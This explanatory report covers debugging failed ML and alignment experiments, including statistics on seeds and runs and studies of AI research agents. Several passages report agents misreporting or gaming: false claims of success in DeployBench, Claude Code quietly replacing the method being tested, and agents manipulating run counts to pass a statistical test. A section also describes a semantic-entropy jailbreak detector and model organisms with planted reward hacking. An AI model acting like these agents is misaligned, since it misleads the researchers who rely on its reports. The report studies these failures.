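The larger test is the most informative, but reading the answers gives about eight times as much information per hour. If the reading turns up nothing, the researcher has lost only half an hour. Ranking tests by information per hour can undervalue a test that is useful mainly in combination with another, because the ranking covers only the next step.

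A researcher may also care more about getting the experiment to work than about fully explaining the failure. In *Decision theoretic troubleshooting* (1995), Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse look for the sequence of observations and repairs with the lowest expected cost. In the simplest case, a single fault lies in part *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and checking and repairing that part costs *cᵢ*. Checking part 1 before part 2 costs *c₁* + (1 − *p₁*)*c₂* on average, and the reverse order costs *c₂* + (1 − *p₂*)*c₁*. Part 1 should come first if *p₁*/*c₁* is greater than *p₂*/*c₂*. A five-minute check of a file path can therefore be worth doing before an overnight run, even if the path is unlikely to be the cause.

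Engineers reason in much the same way without calculating entropies. At each stage, an agent in Amazon's system chooses the test that needs the fewest resources and could reject its current explanation. When a training job on eight machines ran out of memory, the agent reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes, read the code to find the responsible operation, and confirmed the explanation with a small calculation on an ordinary processor. Finding the cause took about half an hour on one machine. For comparison, Wen and colleagues cite an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose an escalated training failure on another company's platform.

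### The standard tests

Reproducing a baseline, as in the example above, is a good early test because it can rule out many faults in the data, training code and scoring at once. But the new method usually has some code of its own, which the baseline doesn't test. A failed reproduction is also ambiguous unless the original paper gives all its settings.

A smaller test is to train the model on a tiny dataset, often a single batch, until it has more or less memorised the examples. Almost any working model can do this, so if the loss does not fall, there is probably a bug or a badly wrong setting, and the researcher finds out in seconds. Researchers can also check the loss before training. An untrained classifier with no preference among *C* answers should have a loss of about ln *C*, or 2.3 for ten answers. A much higher value suggests a problem with the labels, the loss function or the starting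 weights.

*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages 18 such checks in a library and tests them on 191 models that were not used to develop it, each planted with one or more of 17 kinds of silent bug. The checks detected 78 per cent of the bugs, compared with 48 per cent for a tool that monitors training, and typically took about a second per model. However, tests of this kind could catch only three of 28 real PyTorch bugs from a programming forum and three of 18 silent training errors from a separate collection. Most of the real bugs were outside the model's code, for example in data processing or the training loop. A model can also memorise wrong labels, so passing the tiny-dataset test is weak evidence that the full experiment is sound.

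Planting a known effect tests whether the experiment could have succeeded. In the deception example, the researcher could modify a copy of the model so that its deception rate is four points lower, confirm the difference on several thousand questions, and then run the original 200-question comparison on this copy. If the comparison usually misses the planted difference, the original null result is weak evidence against the idea. Working out how many seeds and questions would be enough takes a separate calculation.

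Alignment researchers plant effects on a larger scale with "model organisms", which are models they train to misbehave in a controlled way. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* used 108 of them to examine methods that train a model to answer similar inputs alike. These methods generally reduced reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, but increased sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Because the researchers had created the misbehaviour, they knew it was there. But a planted problem may be easier to detect than one that arises naturally. Gwardys cites a study of five collections of machine learning faults that found only a minority of them realistic.

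An ablation helps when a method has several parts and the researcher suspects one of them. If removing that part changes nothing, the part may be useless or redundant, or a bug may have left it disconnected from the rest of the model. Checking whether its weights changed during training can distinguish a disconnected part from one that works but doesn't help.

When one version of an experiment works and a later one does not, the researcher can use bisection to find the change that broke it. The researcher tests the version halfway between the two. If it works, the bad change came later, and otherwise it came earlier, so each run halves the number of changes left to check. Finding one bad change among *n* takes about log₂ *n* runs, which is six for 64 changes and ten for about 1,000.

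Bisection relies on every verdict being right. If noise makes each verdict wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance of getting six correct in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. Repeating doubtful runs adds work, but usually less than continuing the search after a wrong verdict. If two changes cause a failure only in combination, bisection will identify the later one, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that it contains the whole fault.

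Researchers can also narrow down a fault within a single version by comparing the program's intermediate values with those of a trusted implementation and looking for where they diverge. *TTrace* (2025) automates this for models trained across many processors. Its tool detected all 11 known silent bugs in its test set and three new ones. Harmless rounding errors make some disagreement inevitable, so the comparison needs a threshold. Wen and colleagues at Amazon set theirs at four times the noise floor. Runs with no known defect reached up to 3.44 times the floor, while runs that failed because of a known defect started at 4.35 times, so the threshold separated the two groups, but with little room on either side.

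### A jailbreak detector that missed jailbreaks

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of AI systems trying and failing to carry out research. Trehan and Chopra built six agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate ideas, turn them into testable hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the output, decide what to revise after a failure, and outline the paper. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. These models date from 2025, and current ones may avoid some of their mistakes.

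Three of the four attempts failed, and none of the three properly tested its hypothesis. In one, on teaching agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, the coding system kept installing an abandoned software library. Even when its instructions named an alternative, it attributed unrelated errors to the new library and went back to the old one, undoing a correct repair.

Another attempt combined a method for planning ahead with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training completed less than 1 per cent of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the planning method, which was the point of the project, with a simpler algorithm. The test environment was also too easy to show an advantage for either the new system or its baseline, because both avoided almost every catastrophe. The comparison used only one seed.

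The remaining failure occurred in an experiment on training a model to predict what matters in an image instead of every pixel. The code gave the learner zeros in place of its rewards and stopped the new training signal from reaching part of the model. An ablation could have exposed the second bug, since removing the signal would have made little difference. The baseline performed 95 per cent below established benchmarks, but the system still tested the hypothesis. The evaluation agent recognised only afterwards that the experiment was invalid. It correctly attributed the failure to the set-up and recommended rebuilding it before testing the idea again.

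The successful attempt also began with a failure. The agents wanted to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They reasoned that a jailbreak would create a conflict between following instructions and refusing, so the model's answers to it would vary. Their detector sent the model the same prompt several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups using the formula given earlier. High "semantic entropy" was supposed to indicate a jailbreak. It is 1.52 bits if five answers split into two refusals, two harmful replies and one evasion, and zero if all five are refusals.

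The original hypotheses predicted that using semantic entropy to detect jailbreaks would clearly beat a simpler measure of consistency and work on a second benchmark. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the detector missed between 85 and 98 per cent of the harmful prompts, and simpler methods consistently did better. The revision agent then changed the question from whether the detector works to why it fails. The explanations in its new hypotheses included sensitivity to the detector's settings, differences in answer length, and a tendency for better-aligned models to give the same refusal every time.

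Trehan and Chopra report that this last explanation accounts for 73 to 97 per cent of the missed prompts. Well-aligned models refused harmful prompts in nearly identical words, and the detector classified the prompts as safe because the answers were consistent. This gave the agents direct evidence against an assumption behind the idea, that harmful prompts make a model's answers inconsistent, so they did not have to rely on eliminating every other cause.

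The diagnosis is convincing but has some gaps. The agents planned to identify uniform refusals by their many duplicates and few groups, but any set of answers with low entropy tends to have few groups, so the informative evidence is that the repeated answers were refusals. The benchmark required the detector to flag harmful prompts whether or not the model complied with them, so a prompt that the model safely refused five times counted as a miss. A detector meant only to catch successful jailbreaks might have a much lower miss rate. The result also depended on the detector's settings, and the agents had replaced the usual way of comparing meanings with one that works without access to the model's internals. The paper therefore limits its conclusion to this version of semantic entropy.

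Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions. Trehan and Chopra rated the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95 per cent AI. The revision agent decided to investigate the failure. But people chose the research areas and selected this idea, preferring one that the system could probably complete over a more novel one. They approved the experimental plans at a high level, adjusted the agents' instructions during the work, and stopped most of the failed experiments without consulting the revision agent. In the jailbreak project, people also noticed degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents had not flagged, and they toned down the claims in the draft.

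## Getting broken code and training runs to work

A failed experiment is evidence against an idea only if the experiment ran as intended. Crashes and missing packages cause visible errors, and an agent can test a repair by running the program again. Rerunning a program with a silent bug doesn't reveal the bug, because each run looks normal. There is therefore much better evidence that agents can repair crashes than that they can find silent bugs.

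### Two loops for a failing run

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which lets an unsupervised agent try to improve the training program of a small language model. Fortune (2026) reports that the analyst Janakiram MSV named the design "the Karpathy Loop" and listed its three components: one file that the agent may change, one metric to improve, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. The metric is bits per byte on text the model has not trained on, and lower is better.

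According to the website VibeCodeHQ, the agent makes a single change to the training file, saves it with the version-control program Git, runs it, and reads the score from the log. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it resets the file to its previous state. It then adds one line to a results table and starts again. After a crash, the agent tries a few repairs and gives up if they fail, according to a reader's notes on the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*.

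In VibeCodeHQ's sample table, the original program scores 0.9979. Raising the learning rate improves this to 0.9932, so the agent keeps the change. Decreasing the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, worsens the score to 1.0013. The table records that score, the memory used, "discard" and "decrease batch size", but not why the change failed. Smaller batches may be a bad idea, they may need a lower learning rate, or the run may have been unlucky. The training log might help to decide, but each run overwrites the previous run's log.

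The time limit adds another ambiguity to low scores. A model may score worse because the method is bad, or because the agent implemented a good method inefficiently and the model completed fewer training steps before time ran out.

The loop also has advantages. Because the agent changes one thing at a time in a working program, the source of a crash is usually clear. Dropping failures also saves time when runs take little compute. In a larger project on eight processors, Karpathy's system kept 29 changes from 276 experiments, according to Garry's List, and explaining the other 247 would have been a lot of work. But such a loop can keep better records. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, also called AutoResearch, that LinkedIn developed independently. Along with the best model, it delivers the code of the variants it tried and a report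 that includes what didn't work.

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out whole research projects, does more to repair failed runs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The simpler one modifies a working program that people supply. When an experiment crashes, a coding assistant receives the code and the error message and has up to four attempts to fix the code. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, four attempts would repair 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent, of crashes. Real attempts are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood an error may keep making the same wrong repair.

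The more ambitious version writes its own code and searches a tree of experiments:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 writes a plan and a program, and the system runs the program.
2. If the program raises an error, the system stores the message and marks that experiment as buggy.
3. If the program finishes, GPT-4o examines its graphs. A missing legend or a misleading plot also makes the experiment buggy, and the system stores the criticism.
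4. The system picks several experiments to extend in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy one, and Claude Sonnet 4 writes a new version that tries to fix the problem. Otherwise it picks a promising experiment that worked and tries to improve it.

For each experiment in the tree, the system stores the code, plan, error message, scores and a review of the code by OpenAI's o3. This gives it far more information for a repair than a single row in a table would. The system can also repeat an experiment with other seeds.

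The system still loses information between its four stages, which are a first working version, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the most promising experiment, and the next stage builds only on that one, so a sound method is dropped if its bug hasn't been fixed by then. The labels are also crude, since "buggy" covers both a crash and an unlabelled axis, and "non-buggy" means only that the program finished and its graphs looked acceptable.

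| Event | Autoresearch | The AI Scientist's tree search |
|---|---|---|
| The run crashes | The agent tries a few repairs, then logs one line | The system stores the error and may return to it later |
| The run finishes with a worse score | The agent resets the code and keeps the score and a short description | The code and scores stay available until the stage ends |
| A silent bug lowers the score | The agent discards the idea | The search favours other experiments |
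| A silent bug raises the score | The agent keeps the bug and builds on it | The bug may pass into the next stage |

People did some of the checking for silent bugs in the experiment that made The AI Scientist well known. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, and one of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team had chosen the three partly by checking that the code correctly implemented the idea, and they list incorrect implementations among the common failures.

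### Making research code run

Agents often have to install someone else's code before they can start an experiment. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 such tasks, using the OpenHands scaffold. For each task, the agent received a paper, its code and a new virtual machine with none of the required software, and had 10 to 60 minutes. A hidden program then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments.

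| Model | All 51 tasks | 25 AI tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 32.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 16.0% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 0.0% |

Of the 181 failed attempts, 82 ended with a crash, missing package or compilation error that a general check could detect. The other 99 passed that check but failed the check written for the specific paper. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own before running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it wrongly reported success.

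One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models with little compute. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The paper's experiment also needed a package that the agent had not installed, so the experiment crashed when the hidden program ran it. The agent would have seen this failure if it had tried the real experiment. GPT-5.3-Codex stopped early and wrongly reported success in 12 of its 51 attempts. In all 12, it had run a meaningful test, but the test checked the wrong thing or covered too little.

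After a command failed, agents also read the logs or changed the command more often in successful attempts (53 per cent of the time) than in failed ones (36 per cent), where they more often waited or retried. The gap may partly reflect harder tasks in the failed attempts, but reading logs and changing commands are also part of a good repair. To install a storage system from 2011, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility layer and edited eight other files. GPT-5.4-Mini tried simple substitutions on the same system, then stopped and accurately reported that it had only partly succeeded.

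The scores probably understate what agents can do now, because the time limits were short and newer models have come out. Progress on related work has been quick. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) has 19 tasks drawn from a competition to train a GPT-2 model in the shortest time. The agent started each task with the previous record's working program and had to reproduce the next improvement. The leading reasoning models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

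OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related test in which the agent looks for its own ways to speed up a small training program that already works, using one processor. The score is the fraction of the original training time that the agent removes. The best human solution scores 72.38 per cent, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

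LinkedIn's figures come from ordinary company work. Its other system, AutoTorch, mainly rebuilds older models in the PyTorch framework. The agent writes a model, a set of programs tests it, and the agent repairs whatever fails. A typical model took four rounds, and one took 17. Of 115 attempts, 92 reached full-scale training and 77 (67 per cent of all attempts) produced models that met the quality requirements. Ray and colleagues describe the agents only as coding and reasoning agents run through GitHub Copilot, so readers can't attribute the results to a particular language model. Engineers had to approve each design before full training, and some models needed about two days of manual fixes.

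Some failures come from the harness, the software that launches and scores the experiments. In LinkedIn's AutoResearch, the agent diagnoses these faults from the error logs and proposes a change to the harness, which then goes through code review and integration tests. The system stores successful repairs so that later runs don't have to diagnose the same fault again. This could save a lot of time, because one fault in a harness can spoil every experiment that uses it. The review is important because an agent that edits the harness could also change how it scores its experiments. Ray and colleagues give no success rate for these repairs. They report that AutoResearch improved 28 of 100 models, but that figure mostly depends on whether the agent found a better design.

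### Giving agents diagnostic tools

An obvious way to improve repair is to give agents better diagnostic tools. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 67 of them. Some inspect data for problems such as missing values, some check code for mismatched dimensions, and others look for plateaus in a training curve. To build the library, Yu and colleagues studied failed attempts, wrote a tool to supply the evidence the agent had lacked, and kept the tool if the agent then overcame the original failure.

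The agents had to improve a starter program's score by more than 10 per cent. On 25 test tasks, with ten attempts at each, the tools did not help models that had no training in using them. Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate was 65.2 per cent without the tools and 61.2 per cent with them, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 64.8 to 62.4 per cent. Neither drop is strong evidence of harm, because the 95 per cent margin of error on such a difference is about eight points if the attempts are independent. Hints based on the solution raised Gemini's success rate to 68.4 per cent without the tools and 74.4 per cent with them, which shows that Gemini could use the evidence but needed help deciding what to look for.

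Yu and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. It first imitated successful attempts by Gemini and then practised with reinforcement learning. A difficulty with such training is that the final score does not show which earlier checks were useful. An agent may inspect the scale of its data early on and benefit only much later, when it decides to rescale them. So the training also gave each tool call a credit of its own:

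credit = average of log [P(call | history and solution) / P(call | history)]

P is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns to each token of the call, and the average is over those tokens and several solution summaries. The credit is positive if knowing a correct solution makes the call more likely. If knowing the solution doubles the probability of every token, the credit is ln 2, or about 0.69.

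With the tools, training raised Qwen's success from 35.6 to 69.2 per cent, above both untrained commercial models. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result reached 48.0 per cent. When Yu and colleagues shuffled the credits among similar calls, the model still reached 59.2 per cent, so roughly half of the gain over final-result training did not depend on crediting the right call. The trained model used the information in the tools' output. Hiding that output lowered its success by 14.8 points, while rewording the output lowered it by only 0.8.

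On ten tasks with new data sources or prediction targets, the trained model's success rate rose from 31 to 48 per cent. All the tasks were synthetic, and Yu and colleagues used only one training seed. Still, the experiment suggests that a lack of diagnostic skill can look like a lack of tools, and that training can improve that skill even in a fairly small model.

### Bugs that took researchers days

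OpenAI tests its models on bugs from its own research. An earlier test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, used problems that had delayed the company's projects, but a review found that some could not be solved under the test conditions. The current test, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, contains 41 bugs that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 per cent, which corresponds to 32 of the 41.

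This is below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" capability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also placed the previous family of models below High. Because there were only 41 bugs, the margin of error on Astra's score is about 13 points. Even with a 78 per cent success rate on each bug, a model would have a 47 per cent chance (0.78³) of getting past three independent bugs of this difficulty without help.

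The result is strong evidence that agents can do more than reinstall packages, since a bug that takes up days of a researcher's time rarely has a simple error message. But OpenAI does not report crashes and silent bugs separately. The test also starts from experiments in which researchers had already found a problem. In everyday research, an agent must first suspect that a low score comes from a bug, and it may instead conclude that the idea was bad.

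Six tasks in the evaluation come closer to that situation. The model has to rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments, without being told what to look for. These tasks are especially relevant to alignment research, but the overall score does not show how well Astra did on them.

### Finding silent training errors

Automatic checks can catch some silent bugs without an agent, though the ones that Gwardys tested cover little beyond the model's own code. They caught three of the 28 forum cases, which is somewhat better than it sounds because only nine of the cases were silent bugs. Another 13 raised a visible error, and six turned out to be questions. The checks could not detect, for example, that one program shuffled inputs and labels separately, so that examples no longer matched their labels.

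Other tools, such as TrainCheck, monitor the run itself. Jiang and colleagues developed TrainCheck alongside their collection of silent errors. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) explains that it infers invariants, relations that should hold throughout training, and raises an alarm when a run breaks one. In the BLOOM case, an invariant might be that copies of a layer on different processors stay identical, and checking this could have exposed the bug much sooner.

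Comparing against a trusted version is more direct, and it works on mature software. *TTrace* found three new bugs in the latest stable releases of two libraries for training large models. NVIDIA has confirmed all three and fixed two.

LinkedIn's AutoTorch first trains a new model for 30 steps to check whether the loss falls, whether corrections reach the weights, and whether the outputs are nearly constant. When it converts an old TensorFlow model, it also feeds the same inputs to the trusted original and the new version and compares their predictions. A conversion error that leaves the program running will usually change some of those predictions. A completely new model has no old version to compare with, only a target score. Fifteen of the 92 completed runs fell short of the quality requirements, and Ray and colleagues do not say how many contained bugs and how many were just weaker models.

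Many alignment experiments are new in this sense, so a researcher can compare the parts with trusted versions but not the final result. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* concludes that detecting silent bugs effectively requires checks designed for each use. Agents could save researchers much of this work by writing a few checks for every experiment, such as a test that the scoring script has loaded the newly trained weights.

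Agents can also create silent bugs while repairing crashes. A repair usually looks successful once the error is gone, but an agent can get rid of the error by removing whatever caused it. Claude Code did something similar in Trehan and Chopra's study when it replaced a slow planning method that was the point of the experiment. In the undated blog post *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a researcher who regularly asks models to reproduce an old paper writes that they still follow wrong leads when debugging, or make false assumptions to get around a failure. The researcher expected these problems to disappear within a year.

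### Where repair still limits research

Diagnosing obvious failures no longer seems to be the main limit on research. Agents did all the engineering in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and LinkedIn's teams estimate that moving a model to the new framework now takes about two weeks instead of eight. Some of the remaining delay comes from waiting for machines and people. AutoTorch's later repair rounds typically took 46 minutes each, but a finished model took more than two days, including engineers' review time. Installing unfamiliar code may still be slow, though the best evidence on this comes from models that are no longer the strongest.

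The reliability version of the bottleneck claim holds up better, because repairing crashes doesn't fix silent bugs and can add to them. Suppose 40 of 100 experiments crash and six of the 60 that finish contain a silent bug, leaving 54 sound results and six wrong ones. An agent then repairs all 40 crashes, but eight of the repaired programs no longer test the original idea. Sound results rise by more than half, to 86, but wrong ones more than double, to 14. All 100 runs have now finished without an error, so the researcher can't tell from the logs which 14 are wrong.

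In alignment research, checking is often quick enough to help with this problem. When a training run takes half an hour, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a team can rerun a method with a known effect after every major repair. This is much harder when each run trains a large model for days.

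## Telling a bad idea from noise, a bug or a weak test

Even when a program works correctly, chance can make a good idea look bad. Researchers can calculate this risk before they start. Some of the best evidence on how agents handle the other causes of failure comes from a competition to train a small language model efficiently. Agents have run thousands of experiments in this competition, and companies have published the logs.

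### How many runs a comparison needs

A researcher who compares a new training method with a baseline runs each of them *n* times with different seeds. The standard deviation of the scores between runs, σ, measures the noise floor, and δ is the smallest true difference the researcher wants to detect. *Statistical primer* gives the usual formula for comparing a treated group with a control group:

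*n* = 2σ²(1.960 + 0.842)² / δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

The 1.960 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so if the methods are equally good, the researcher will wrongly declare a difference one time in 20. The 0.842 sets the power, the probability of detecting a true difference of δ, at 80 per cent. If δ equals σ, each method needs about 16 runs. Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many, or 63.

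The formula treats σ as known. When the researcher has to estimate σ from the same few runs, the exact requirement is 17 runs instead of 16. With three runs of each method, a common choice, the test has 80 per cent power only if the true difference is at least about three standard deviations.

Many researchers and agents judge methods only by which one scored higher. If the new method is truly better by one standard deviation, it will still look worse in 24 per cent of comparisons with one seed each, 11 per cent with three seeds each and 2 per cent with eight.

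In the deception example, a fair test would compare the new training with a control training on ordinary examples. The noise in each score comes partly from the choice of 200 questions, which contributes a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If seeds contribute another 2 points, the total is √(3.5² + 2²), or about 4 points. Detecting a four-point gain then takes 16 runs of each training method, and a single run of each would detect it only about 10 per cent of the time. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, six runs would be enough, but no number of questions would bring the requirement below four, because extra questions do not reduce the variation between seeds. (If every run answers the same questions, some of the question noise cancels out.)

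Variation between random seeds can exceed the sampling error that researchers usually quote. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, found the variation to be roughly twice as large.

Noise is hard to estimate from a few runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of runs of the same reinforcement learning program, with five seeds each, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Small samples also tend to understate the standard deviation. An unlucky sample of five could lead a researcher to plan seven runs per method when the comparison needs 17. Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 runs to estimate the standard deviation.

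With the half-hour training runs of Chen and colleagues, 16 runs of each method would take 16 hours on one processor.

### Comparing runs on the same seed

A cheaper design runs both methods on the same seeds and looks at the difference within each pair. If a lucky seed helps both methods, the luck cancels out. With a correlation of ρ between the paired scores, the formula becomes:

number of pairs ≈ 15.7(1 − ρ)σ²/δ²

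With ρ = 0.9 and δ = σ, this gives 1.6, which rounds up to two pairs, or four runs in total instead of 32. But two pairs provide only two differences from which to estimate the spread. To allow for this, the standard test for small samples requires an average difference of 12.7 standard errors instead of 1.96, which lowers its power to about 20 per cent. Four pairs raise the power to 83 per cent, so the corrected requirement is eight runs, still far fewer than 32. For any comparison with fewer than about 30 results per group, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends the exact calculation.

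Runs that share a seed can have outcomes correlated at 0.9 or higher. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained simulated governments to set taxes, with and without a universal basic income, on 22 shared seeds. Correlations between the paired outcomes ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the paired analysis gave a range of −0.052 to −0.027 for the effect on wealth inequality, a clear reduction. Treating the same runs as independent gave a range of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

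Sharing a random seed between two methods may help less with language models, because training magnifies small differences. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) changed one weight of a small network by the smallest amount the computer could represent, and the trained model was substantially different. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied. Fixing the data order lowered this only to 0.0076. The results of two methods may therefore differ by chance almost as much with a shared seed as without one.

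In *Loopback Transformer* (2026), the new model's loss differed from a standard model's by −0.0047, +0.0011 and −0.0064 on three shared seeds. Someone who had run only the second seed would have concluded that the new design was slightly worse. If the average difference of −0.0033 is real and the spread is typical, detecting it would take about 12 pairs of runs. Researchers should measure how strongly the two models' losses correlate across shared seeds in their own experiment before relying on that correlation.

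### Showing that a method makes no difference

A null result does not establish that two methods are equally good. To claim that they are equivalent, a researcher has to choose a margin below which a difference would not matter, and then show that the true difference lies within it. If the methods are identical, the researcher needs about 17.1σ²/δ² runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this, where δ is now the margin.

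Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, applied an equivalence test to an earlier study in which Knopov had run two training methods twice each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006, which was within the 0.01 margin, but the test could not confirm equivalence. With two runs per method, it had only about a 3 per cent chance of confirming it. Knopov and Shvai estimate that 12 runs per method were needed, but they estimated σ from so few runs that the true number could be anywhere from 4 to 3,542.

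Capability checks in alignment research, which aim for a null result, call for this kind of test.

### Eighteen models on the same research problem

The most detailed study of how agents handle such noise is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for automated research. It reports 153 runs by agents using 18 models. Each agent worked alone on a machine with eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest of the leading runs lasted 8.7 days.

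The task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, the competition on which Zhao and colleagues based their speedrunning benchmark. The agents had to train a GPT with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps (updates of the model's weights) as possible. Most of the useful changes were to the optimiser, which calculates those updates. Agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps, which had not yet been accepted.

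To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe whose true average loss was exactly 3.28 would pass about one time in a thousand, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between seeds. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in earlier experiments had manipulated that number to pass the statistical test.

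The table lists some of the best runs from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. The last column shows the share of steps the agent removed, out of the 690 that separate the starting recipe from the human claim.

| Model | Scaffold | Steps after 24 hours | Best steps | Days | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
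| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok CLI | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the agents after the same amount of time, number of experiments or amount of text written. No agent invented a fundamentally new method, and almost all found similar ideas. According to Prime Intellect, they differed mainly in how they ran and interpreted experiments.

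### What the agents did with failed ideas

Prime Intellect gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, it also discovered that the same recipe gives a slightly different loss even on the same seed, which the instructions had deliberately left out. This happens because graphics processors do not perform every calculation identically each time.

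Repeat runs on the same seed varied much less than runs on different seeds, so several agents began to compare recipes on a shared seed, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute. Their reasoning has a gap, because two runs of one recipe may stay close on a shared seed while runs of two different recipes drift apart. The variation between repeat runs is also not always small. In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), repeat runs of language models on the same seed differed by up to 0.0029. This is comparable to the standard deviations of 0.002 to 0.006 between seeds that *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) measured for a 125-million-parameter model.

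Weaker models often misread failures. They abandoned families of ideas after one seed, treated crashes in their own code as evidence against the idea, and discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalisation, which rescales each row of a weight update, because of scaling bugs it had introduced. A method of this kind had already given another agent a modest gain in an earlier Prime Intellect study, so Grok probably abandoned a useful idea.

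Stronger models used their runs more selectively. They repeated borderline results on three seeds and ran all eight only when the extra runs seemed worthwhile given their estimate of the noise.

Kimi K3 diagnosed a failure more thoroughly when it tried SOAP, an alternative optimiser. Its first attempt ended with a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for its existing optimiser. The result was so bad that the agent suspected a fault and tested SOAP on a small artificial problem. SOAP barely made progress there too, with an error of 0.79 after 400 steps compared with 0.008 for a basic optimiser. The agent then found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the loss. It traced this to a running average that the program had carried over wrongly between coordinate systems, so it rebuilt the average after each change of coordinates.

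In full training, the repaired version reached a loss of 3.57. The repair closed about four fifths of the gap with the existing optimiser, but SOAP was still clearly worse, and the agent rejected it. The diagnosis of the bug is convincing because the same fault appeared in both settings and the repair helped in both. The verdict on SOAP is less certain because the remaining gap could come from settings that suited the old optimiser or from another bug.

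### How noisy the study itself is

In Prime Intellect's results, two runs by the same model in the same scaffold were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could therefore be noise, but its 150-step lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing.

The published figures are also the best of several attempts. In most cases Prime Intellect started at least three runs, chose the most promising after about 24 hours and continued only that one. If the runs vary as much as the 54-step gap suggests, the best of three will be about 40 steps ahead of a typical run by luck. This makes every model look better than it typically performs, especially any model that had extra attempts. The chosen runs then continued for very different lengths of time.

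Kimi K3 did better in Prime Agent, Prime Intellect's own scaffold, than in Kimi Code, but the best results in the two scaffolds differed by 44 steps, which is within the variation between runs. Prime Intellect has an interest in showing that its tools work, but it has published the agents' logs so others can check them.

The claims about diagnosis are based mostly on reading those logs. Prime Intellect doesn't report how many good ideas each model wrongly abandoned, or whether measuring the noise made agents do better. Stronger models may be both more likely to measure it and better at everything else. Someone could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the agents to measure the noise first. Nobody appears to have done this, or to have published a rerun with newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

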